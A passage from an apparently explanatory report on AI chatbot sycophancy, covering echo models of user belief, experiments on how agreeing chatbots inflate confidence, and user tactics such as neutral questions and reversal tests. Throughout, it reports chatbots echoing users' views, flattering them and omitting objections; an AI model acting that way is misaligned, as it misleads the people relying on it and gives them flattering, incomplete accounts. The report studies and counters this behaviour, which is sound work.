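The last column applies to every view she has asked about, including the first. The first "yes" justified 78 percent confidence when she heard it. After nine more "yes" answers on unrelated questions, her confidence in that first view should be back at 70 percent. If she assumed an echo rate of one half and never revised it, she would stay at 78 percent on all ten views.

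A "no" to the eleventh question would instead show that the chatbot wasn't a pure echo, so her confidence in the ten earlier views should rise to 90 percent, while her confidence in the eleventh should fall to 37 percent. Real chatbots are rarely so simple, and a "no" from one that echoes only some of the time is much weaker evidence. But it should still make the chatbot's earlier agreements somewhat more credible.

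To update correctly, the tenant therefore needs to start with some doubt about the chatbot, remember what she told it before each reply, and be willing to lower her confidence in old answers. She also has to consider the ways it might actually mislead her. If a user watches for invented facts but never considers that a chatbot might leave true ones out, she again has a wrong model of it, and the 1 percent limit no longer protects her.

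Real people probably learn about an AI's reliability more slowly than a perfectly rational user would. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who saw an AI succeed or fail at tasks revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Unlike these participants, chatbot users often can't see when the AI has failed.

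### How other researchers have responded

Follow-up papers have mostly extended Chandra and colleagues' model rather than disputed it. Konigsberg added a friend who talks with the user for ten rounds after the user has talked to the bot, and who assumes the user is an ordinary honest source. When the bot made things up and always echoed the user, a naive user's friend ended up 11.4 points less confident in the truth than if the user had talked to an honest bot. For an informed user's friend, the difference was 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but pass on almost as much distortion as naive ones.

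That conclusion seems too strong, because the measure doesn't distinguish spreading a falsehood from having nothing to pass on. A bot that always echoes and invents its facts gives an informed user no information about the question. She stays at 50 percent, and her friend does too, on average. The 9.8 points are what the friend would have learned if the user had talked to an honest bot. A naive user's friend also averages about 50 percent, but for a worse reason, which is that half of these users are almost certain of the truth and the other half are almost certain of the falsehood.

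Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, accept that sycophantic bots mislead rational users and look for a remedy. Their program monitors a simulated user's beliefs and intervenes when her confidence rises quickly and her uncertainty falls. One version saves her beliefs when they look healthy and restores them later if she resists correction. This reduced the share of conversations that ended in extreme belief from 53.6 to 9.0 percent. Another version cut the share to zero, but only by keeping users' beliefs near 50 percent and stopping them from learning anything.

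Nobody can restore a real person's earlier beliefs. The warning sign is also ambiguous, because a user learning the truth from an honest advisor becomes more confident too. Beaumaster and Schrater acknowledge that the program intervenes whether or not the belief is correct. They also tested the program with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the bot, but the user was still simulated.

Another extension lets the echo rate change. As *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes it, the chatbot in Gallacher's model becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is, which speeds up the slide into false belief. This also creates a problem for the informed user, who assumes a constant echo rate, because what she learned in the first twenty rounds may no longer be true by the fiftieth. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) criticizes both models on more technical grounds, for relying on heuristic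 arguments and case studies to explain how users move into false belief, and proposes a more systematic mathematical treatment.

The news site The Decoder reported the original paper under the headline *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. The results came from simulations rather than a formal proof, and The Decoder notes that they don't show how often real people go through such spirals with today's chatbots.

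*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed over 390,000 messages from real conversations between chatbots and 19 people whose chats contained delusional beliefs. The pattern was consistent with people and chatbots amplifying each other's false beliefs. People had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots, while the chatbots' influence on them lasted longer. The strongest influence was that of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues' bot is not influenced by its earlier messages, so it would switch sides as soon as the user did. A real chatbot that has spent an hour supporting a belief may go on supporting it even after the user begins to doubt it.

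## What does an AI's agreement do to people's confidence?

Researchers can test whether agreement raises people's confidence by randomly assigning them to chatbots that differ in how much they agree with users. The choice of comparison group matters because a critical chatbot may lower people's confidence. If an agreeable chatbot's users end up more confident than a critical one's, that doesn't prove the agreeable chatbot raised their confidence.

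### Conversations about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes how they worked in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate and affirm one group's views, and to question another group's views and open that group up to other perspectives. A third group talked with GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked with it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

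*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that people became more certain and more extreme after talking with the sycophantic chatbot, and less so after talking with the disagreeable one. The sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are modest, about what one might expect from a few minutes' talk about issues on which most people have already made up their minds.

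GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. The clear effects came from chatbots told to take a side, so they may be larger than an ordinary chatbot would produce.

The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A conversation about immigration contains almost no evidence about how empathetic someone is, so this part of the effect can't be a reasonable response to evidence and looks much more like a response to praise.

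### Conversations about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied questions about whether someone behaved well, which have no factual answer. They first compared 11 AI models with people and reported that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often.

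That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, so it is easy to misread. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action 39 percent of the time. The models exceeded this by 38 to 55 points, according to the captions in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On average they endorsed about 87 percent of actions, more than twice the human rate. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases on average, ranging from 18 percent for Gemini to 79 percent for Qwen.

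Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such replies affect the person who asked. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between the sycophantic and the critical replies on seven-point scales.

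| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The critical replies may account for part of these differences. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, people felt 25 percent more in the right after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the critical one. That implies averages of about 5.2 and 4.2, the second of which is close to the middle of the scale. Some people in the second group probably felt more in the right before the conversation, and the critical replies made them less sure.

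The experiments also can't show that the extra conviction was mistaken. In the imagined dilemmas, the sycophantic reply moved participants away from the Reddit verdict, which they hadn't seen. That verdict is a reasonable guide to what other people would think, but it doesn't settle who was right. For the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's own account. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case those who used the sycophantic chatbot were closer to the truth.

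Participants preferred the chatbots that endorsed them. They rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted those chatbots' competence 6 to 8 percent more, and were 13 percent more inclined to return with similar questions.

In the labelling experiment, participants read identical replies, but half believed that a person had written them and half that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less and rated the replies lower. But the label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Trusting the AI less evidently didn't lead people to discount what it told them.

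This result is discouraging for anyone hoping a warning label would help, but it doesn't show whether people discount an echo of their own view. Knowing that an AI wrote the reply doesn't tell readers whether it would have endorsed the other side just as readily. The imaginary human advisor had also heard only the participant's account.

Sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who saw the advisor as more objective. We would expect this if they treated its agreement as an impartial judgment. But the researchers didn't control how objective the advisor seemed, and people may call an advisor objective because it has just convinced them.

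### Is talking to a chatbot enough to raise confidence?

People can also grow more confident just from spending time on a question. In Naveed and Fain's study of policy discussions, described in the first section, confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The gains did not differ significantly between the study's four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, even though on one benchmark the blunt version agreed with users' stated views 55 percent of the time and the most fawning one 90 percent. A neutral model would score 50 percent.

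Confidence fell in 9.7 percent of conversations with the fawning version, compared with 3.6 percent with the default version and 13.9 percent with the blunt one. If agreement were the main source of the gain, the fawning version should have produced the largest gain in confidence and the fewest losses. Each version had only about 50 participants, so the study could have missed small effects. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so it is unclear how much confidence they would have gained by thinking about the topic on their own.

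Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included that missing comparison. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating someone's tax bill, investing money, or sharing three dollars with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Those who talked to the chatbot stated their leaning in their opening message, as the tenant did.

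The ordinary chatbot favoured the participant's side. Based on the reported averages, it mentioned about 40 percent of the considerations that supported the participant's leaning and 26 percent of those that opposed it. A second version, instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning, mentioned about 45 percent of the supporting considerations and 15 percent of the opposing ones. Its extra sycophancy came more from leaving out objections than from adding support, and users can't easily notice missing objections.

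Despite this bias, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82 percent expected the gap to grow. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as without a chatbot.

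This is probably because even a biased chatbot raised objections that people hadn't thought of. Someone leaning towards a large gift has probably already considered the reasons for it, so one new reason against it can outweigh several familiar ones in favour. The tenant's chatbot gave her a "yes" and an argument for it, but no objections.

After participants talked to the ordinary chatbot, their choices moved away from their initial leanings, but they were more confident that their final choice was the best one, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. They were no more confident that their initial leaning was right. Many had changed their minds to some degree and were surer of their new position.

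Some of this extra certainty was justified, because errors on the questions with correct answers shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one did but reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. This is probably the best evidence in these experiments that sycophancy itself produces extra confidence. In Batista and Griffiths's number-rule experiment, an ordinary chatbot also raised confidence while very few people found the answer, but the cause there was the chatbot's choice of examples.

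It's unclear how much of the gain in certainty was excessive. A standard deviation of certainty and a standard deviation of error are different units, so we can't subtract one from the other. To find out, we would need to know how often people were right when they said they were, for example, 80 percent certain.

### Panels of AI advisors

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 people for an online experiment in Japanese. Each person made 50 predictions about whether somebody earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. After each prediction, participants saw the advice of one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. They rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after seeing the advice.

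The advisors were simple statistical models called decision trees, each correct on exactly 70 percent of the cases, and a language model wrote out the reasons for their answers. The advisors never received the participant's answer, so they could not have echoed it. The next table shows how average confidence changed with the panel's vote. The last column gives the probability that the majority is right if the advisors' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

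| Panel's vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.40 | 93% |
| 2–1 | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.22 | 70% |
| 5–0 | +0.43 | +0.34 | +0.49 | 99% |
| 4–1 | +0.22 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 93% |
| 3–2 | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.14 | 70% |

Unanimous panels raised confidence in every task. A 2–1 split lowered it, and so did a 3–2 split, except in the dating task, where the fall was not significant. Confidence did not change significantly in any task after a 4–1 vote, so a single dissenter was enough to cancel the gain from unanimity.

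If advisors' errors are independent, the strength of a panel's advice depends only on the difference in votes between the two sides. A 4–1 vote should then be as convincing as a 3–0 vote, since both have a margin of three. Participants' confidence rose clearly after a 3–0 vote but not after a 4–1 vote, which suggests that they responded to unanimity itself. A 2–1 vote should likewise be as convincing as a single advisor's opinion, but in the dating task, a single AI raised confidence by 0.31 points and a 2–1 panel lowered it by 0.22.

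This comparison is only rough. The trees learned from the same 500 examples and must have shared some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Disagreement can also be a sign that a case is hard, and then it is reasonable to lose some confidence.

Unanimous AIs were also persuasive when they were wrong. On the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three AIs contradicted them, but 60 percent of the time when one AI agreed with them. Three chatbots that echo the same guess would look just as unanimous.

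### What people make of a chatbot that agrees too much

Many people don't recognise sycophancy when it favours them. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less inclined to use it again. In Naveed and Fain's study, people rated the two versions instructed to flatter no higher than the default. The blunt version did worst, averaging 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the default. People seem to like roughly as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already give them, so user ratings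 may discourage extreme flattery but not everyday sycophancy.

People who dislike a chatbot's manner may still give weight to its agreement. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful, but it also made them more certain. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI tools, yet the chatbots affected their choices no differently from other participants' choices. About a tenth of the experts had predicted that heavier sycophancy would backfire by prompting people to reconsider, but people instead moved less from where they started.

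There is one hint that experience with AI may help. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after talking to the chatbots than people who used it less. They may have learned to give a chatbot's support less weight, or they may be better at getting useful information out of it.

Flattery may matter mainly because it puts people on guard, in which case they may not suspect a plain "yes" like the tenant's. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a 2026 study by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving vehicles, in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI but hardly changed their attitudes to the vehicles. Novices may be especially vulnerable because they can't easily recognise a bad answer. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help could keep people doing a technical task from correcting their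 misconceptions.

### Praise, arguments or a second opinion?

The tenant might have become more confident because she enjoyed being told she was right, because she found the chatbot's explanation convincing, or because she treated its "yes" as an independent second opinion. An experiment that compares a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one changes all three at once.

Validation from a sycophantic chatbot seems to explain people's enjoyment better than their increased certainty. Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of validation and facts in their third experiment, which had 1,183 participants and used models from three companies. Some sycophantic chatbots gave facts supporting the participant's view, while others only validated it. The disagreeable chatbots were also divided into those that gave facts and those that did not. Validation accounted for people's enjoyment, and one-sided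 facts accounted for their certainty and extremity. According to Iyer, the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots that gave no facts did not differ in their effect on extremity.

Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted its effect on people's choices better than the chatbot's agreement did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. Cheng and colleagues also found that a warm tone had no more effect on participants' judgments than a machine-like one.

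New arguments therefore probably account for much of the effect. That doesn't make the gain in confidence reasonable, because the chatbots had selected the arguments to suit the user's opinion.

The evidence that bare agreement raises confidence comes mostly from the older experiments, in which supposedly human advisors gave only a number. Rathje and colleagues' results with chatbots that gave no facts seem to contradict it, but agreement may well count for more on factual questions. Many people would regard a chatbot's answer of "30 days" as evidence about the law, while few would regard its support for gun control as evidence that gun control is right.

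### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test this by adapting the labelling experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who kept the reply the same and changed only what participants believed about its source. The new experiment could use a factual question, keep the reply the same, and vary only whether participants believe the model had seen their opinion.

Each participant would answer a question like the tenant's, estimate the probability that they were right, and then read the same reply from an AI. Researchers would tell one group that the model had answered without seeing their opinion, and the other that their opinion had been part of its prompt. To avoid deceiving anyone, they could put every question to the model both with and without the participant's answer, and use only the cases where the two replies were identical.

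If confidence rose more in the group whose opinion the model hadn't seen, people would be at least partly discounting the echo. An equal rise in both groups could mean that people overlook the difference between an echo and a second opinion, or that they are responding to praise or arguments, which are the same in both groups.

Two changes to the experiment would remove most of the ambiguity, because the explanations would then predict different results. The model could reply with only an answer, such as "30 days", and give no praise or reasons. A third group could be told that the model was instructed to agree with every user, so its answer clearly carried no information.

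| What raises confidence | Model had not seen the opinion | Model had seen the opinion | Model agrees with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement as evidence, discounted correctly | Large rise | Smaller rise | No rise |
| Agreement as evidence, dependence overlooked | Large rise | Equally large rise | Little or no rise |
| Pleasure at being agreed with | Rise | Same rise | Same rise |
| New arguments | No rise | No rise | No rise |

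The second row describes the mistake in its pure form. Its last entry is the least certain, because a similar disclosure didn't stop participants in Yaniv and colleagues' study from growing more confident. Testing a reply that gives reasons would then show how much arguments add, and whether people discount them when they know the model had read their view.

The choice of model would matter too, because with some models the first two groups would have little reason to differ in confidence. For a user who starts at 70 percent, the figures for Doubao without written reasoning justify 89 percent confidence after an agreeing answer to a neutral question and 85 percent after an agreeing answer to one that included the user's opinion. If individual changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 400 people per group to detect that 4-point difference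 reliably. With a model that echoes the user half the time and is otherwise right four times in five, the justified figures are 90 and 78 percent, and about 45 people per group would be enough.

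## How can a user get an independent opinion from an AI?

The tenant could have asked, "How long does a landlord in this town have to return a deposit?" This question leaves out her conclusion, so she can compare it with the answer afterwards. She could still include the facts, such as where she lives, when she moved out and what the landlord wants to deduct.

### Keeping the opinion out of the question

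In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 openly available models. They asked each question with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. All the models were most accurate with a correct opinion and least accurate with an incorrect one. On average across topics, an incorrect opinion made models get about 20 percent of their otherwise correct answers wrong, while a correct opinion fixed about 53 percent of their otherwise wrong answers.

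Correct opinions fixed so many of the model's mistakes that stating one's view can make the reply more accurate. Suppose a user is right on 70 percent of questions and a model on 60 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. At the rates Seo and colleagues measured, the model's replies would be right about 71 percent of the time if the user always stated an opinion, so the user would gain almost nothing over their own 70 percent. If the user states no opinion, the replies are right only 60 percent of the time, but they match the user's own answer on about 42 questions in 100. Two independent wrong answers to an open-ended question rarely match, so nearly all of those 42 answers are right, and the user knows which other questions to look up.

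Withholding an opinion removes only the echo, not the mistakes that come from a shared source or a one-sided question.

### Asking instead of asserting

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and turned each into ten assertions, some of which began "I believe that" or "I am convinced that". They sent the questions and assertions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI graders then scored the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose with the certainty the user expressed.

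The researchers then tried three remedies on the assertions. The most effective was to have a separate model rewrite the assertion as a question and pass on only the question. Having one model both rewrite and answer worked less well, and telling the model not to be sycophantic helped least. The topics had no settled answers, so the study doesn't show whether the replies also became more accurate.

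A yes-or-no question still names one answer, which can be enough to make an AI agree with it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about each option separately and allowed only "yes" or "no". The table shows how often the models said yes, averaged over both options.

| Wording | Plain question | Statement ending "right?" | Statement ending "maybe?" |
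|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names mentioned | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

If models approve each name 71 percent of the time on average, they must approve both at least 42 percent of the time. That may be reasonable for cats' names, since either would do, but a user who gets a "yes" to "Should I go with Luna?" therefore learns little about how Luna compares with Willow.

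Many recent models agree less when a user adds "right?", but Parikh concludes that they are reacting to the wording rather than showing healthy suspicion. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the plain question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" than with the plain question, and 14 points more often with "maybe?". Parikh's models agreed more with users who sounded unsure, which conflicts with the findings of Dubois and colleagues on certainty. Sounding tentative is therefore not a reliable fix, and it is safer to ask "How long?" than "Is it 30 days?"

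### Attributing the opinion to someone else

A user who needs to mention an opinion could say it is someone else's, because Wang and colleagues found that models tend to follow "I believe" more than "they believe". But the opinion is still in the prompt, and when Dubois and colleagues had models change "I" to "the user" before answering, this helped less than telling them not to be sycophantic.

Attributing a claim to certain sources can also make matters worse. Shapira and colleagues attributed false claims to various sources and found that four recent models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an expert or a reference work. In tests by Seo and colleagues, crediting a wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Of the outside sources they tried, another AI had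 the least influence. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy from 57 to 28 percent, though a model might take it as a request to repeat X.

Shapira and colleagues also told models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false belief still swayed the models about as much as before. Telling a chatbot that one won't mind being contradicted may therefore do little if the prompt still contains one's opinion.

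People find it hard to withhold their opinion when describing a personal conflict because they are usually one of the parties. Retelling the story in the third person might help. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models adopted the narrator's reading of an ambiguous situation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, though a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Models don't always side with the narrator. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a man worried about his girlfriend's caffeine habit. When he ended his story with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was at fault, three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

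### Starting without memory

A stored memory of the user's opinion can undo the benefit of a neutral question. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found more sycophancy than when the models received the chat history itself. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember. A summary might keep "the user believes landlords have 30 days" and drop the doubts she expressed.

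In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests models on questions that touch on a user's stored beliefs, failure rates averaged more than 90 percent on topics such as money and identity. Turning memory off reduced these rates substantially, but not to zero. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout.

Opening a new chat may not be enough for the tenant, because the stored notes can carry over. She needs to switch memory off or use a temporary chat that ignores it. She would then have to retype any useful facts the chatbot had remembered, such as where she lives.

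### Asking for the case against

Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment showed that sycophantic chatbots often mislead by leaving out objections, so an obvious remedy is to ask for them. In the tenant's case, the best argument against her view might be the section of the law that gives landlords only 14 days if they make no deductions.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested a more elaborate version of this idea. They asked models contested yes-or-no questions and added a nudge towards one answer or the other. Their score is

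$$S = \log_{10}\frac{\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{nudge towards yes})}{\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{nudge towards no})}$$

A score of 0 means the nudges make no difference, and a score of 1 means the model says yes ten times as often when the user leans towards yes as when the user leans towards no. The remedy was to give the model ten worked examples in which it had to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. With users who sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 (saying yes 25 times as often under a favourable nudge) to 0.02 (saying yes about equally often under both). Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected, and said yes less than half as often when such users leaned towards yes as when they leaned towards no.

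Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered some models' scores and raised others'. The instruction worked least well when the user sounded certain.

The worked examples also made the models write out several steps, whereas the plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra reasoning. Few users will type ten examples, and the experiment didn't test simply asking for the best case against the user's view. A chatbot can find arguments against a true belief too, so the tenant would still have to check them.

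### The reversal test

Users can make the same comparison as Bhalla and Gligorić by stating one view in one session and its opposite in another. The tenant might write "I think the landlord has at least 30 days" and then, in a fresh session without memory, "I think the landlord has less than 30 days". If the chatbot agrees with both, she has learned nothing about the law, because it could just as easily have done so whichever view was true (a likelihood ratio of 1).

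Suppose instead that it says yes to her view and no to the opposite. In the echo model from earlier in the report, an echo can only produce a "yes", so the "no" must be the chatbot's own judgment. If its judgment is right with probability *a* and stays the same in both sessions, the ratio is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,a}{(1-s)(1-a)} = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

where *s* is the echo rate. This is the ratio for an advisor that never echoes, so a neutral question would give her the same evidence in a single session, without the risk of getting two useless yeses. The main use of the reversal test is therefore to find out how much a chatbot echoes.

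Repeated tests can estimate the echo rate even if the user doesn't know any of the right answers. Let *q* be the probability that the chatbot, when it isn't echoing, favours the first of two opposite views. Its chances of agreeing with each view then add up to

$$[s + (1-s)q] + [s + (1-s)(1-q)] = 1 + s$$

The echo rate is the share of questions on which the chatbot answers yes to both views, minus the share on which it answers no to both. The subtraction is needed because a chatbot whose answers vary between sessions will sometimes give two yeses or two noes by chance.

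For example, the tenant tests 20 points of tenancy law in 40 sessions. The chatbot agrees with both views on 9 points, with one view on 10 and with neither on 1. Her estimate of the echo rate is (9 − 1)/20, or 40 percent. If the chatbot's own accuracy is 0.8, a "yes" to a view she holds with 70 percent confidence justifies raising her confidence to 80 percent. With only 20 questions, the true echo rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 66 percent, which would put her justified confidence between 75 and 86 percent. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the range for her justified confidence would narrow to between 78 and 82 percent.

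A user who tests a model for echoing should use questions like the ones she wants answered, because models echo much more on some topics than on others. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave a small Llama model opposite opinions on 25 topics. On seven of them, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, the model usually agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93 percent. It agreed less than 6 percent of the time with plainly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat. It also agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the opposite claim, so it had a stable preference. Anyone who tested only the first claim could have mistaken that preference for an echo.

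The test also works for moral questions, which have no answer key. *ELEPHANT* (2025) presented models with both sides of moral conflicts and found that in 48 percent of cases the models sided with whoever was writing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the two verdicts contradict each other.

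### Writing down an answer first

Someone who asks a neutral question can still lose the benefit of a second opinion by reading the reply before forming their own. In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another’s Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) had students estimate the dates of 100 historical events, such as the beginning of the Ming dynasty. One group made their own estimates before seeing an advisor's, and the other group saw the advisor's first. Both groups then judged how likely the true date was to fall within a certain range around the advisor's estimate.

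By that point the groups had the same information, but the average probability was 53.1 percent among those who had seen the advisor's estimate first and 48.1 percent among the others. (The true date fell within the range only 18.5 percent of the time, so both groups were far too confident.) Koehler and Beauregard's explanation is that the advisor's number pulled the students' own judgment towards it, and that the students then noticed the two were close and took this as confirmation.

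A later experiment supports this explanation. The researchers asked students who had seen the advisor's estimate to give the answer they would have given without it. Their answers were on average 96 years from the advisor's, compared with 172 years for students who answered before seeing it.

The same thing could happen to the tenant if she reads "30 days" and then thinks she would have said about a month herself. Her opinion would then repeat the chatbot's, which is the reverse of the usual echo. Before she asks, she should write down her answer and her confidence in it, and keep both out of the chat. Paper is safest, because people who have thought hard about a question are more likely to include their conclusion when they ask for advice.

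The drawback of committing to an answer is that people tend to cling to an estimate they have formed themselves, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie experiments showed. The tenant could reduce this risk by deciding in advance to look up the statute if the chatbot disagrees.

### Does a second model help?

A user can seek an independent opinion by asking another company's model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent such models are, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

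The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. By the formula that Clemen and Winkler used for dependent sources, nine models are then worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, Kohli calculates, it would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Making the models reason step by step increased the correlation.

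Language inference is very different from tenancy law. Many of the sentences were also ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. But even on the questions where people largely agreed, nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones, and to 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were about twice as independent.

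A second model is still worth consulting. At an error correlation of 0.39, two models count as 1.4 independent ones. If each is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and the tenant hasn't told either one her guess, one matching answer would raise her confidence from 70 percent to 90. A second would raise it to 94, or to 97 if the models' errors were independent. When Kohli's models disagreed, the majority was right only 63 percent of the time, so conflicting answers are a good reason to check a source that isn't an AI.

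### Do warnings help?

Warning users that chatbots tend to agree with them is easy, but general warnings have worked poorly in related experiments. Koehler and Beauregard cite 1996 work by Wilson and colleagues, in which neither warnings nor payment for accuracy stopped irrelevant numbers from influencing people's estimates. In one of Koehler and Beauregard's own experiments, asking students to rate how much the advisor had influenced them didn't remove the illusion of confirmation. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference to how much it swayed them.

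More specific prompts may work better. Enke and Zimmermann's participants almost stopped double-counting when given a hint to think about what the intermediaries were doing. A chatbot could similarly display "You suggested this answer in your question" beside its "yes". Users could also check whether a chatbot agrees with them more often than they turn out to be right. The simulated users who resisted false beliefs did something similar by repeatedly revising their estimate of the echo rate, which takes much more work than following a one-line warning.

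### Training models to resist

Developers can train models to follow users' opinions less, but the models may also become less likely to accept valid corrections. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 gave in to users much less often than Claude Sonnet 5. But when suggestions came from credible sources and half of them were correct, Opus 5 adopted only 27 percent of them, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98 percent. A model like Opus 5 is better for testing a guess, but it might stick to a wrong answer even after a tenant quotes the statute that contradicts it.

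Giving in to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources appear to depend on some of the same numerical weights inside a model. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported giving in to users. The models gave in less often and their general abilities hardly changed, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

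A cruder intervention can make a model contradict users who are right. Buchan altered the small Llama model's internal values to push it towards disagreement. The model stopped agreeing with both sides on most matters of taste, but its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20 percent. If a model agreed with 96 percent of true statements and 6 percent of false ones, a user who was 70 percent confident in a statement should drop to about 9 percent after hearing "no". If the change lowered the first rate to 77 percent, the user should drop only to about 36 percent, because many more of the users who hear "no" would be right.

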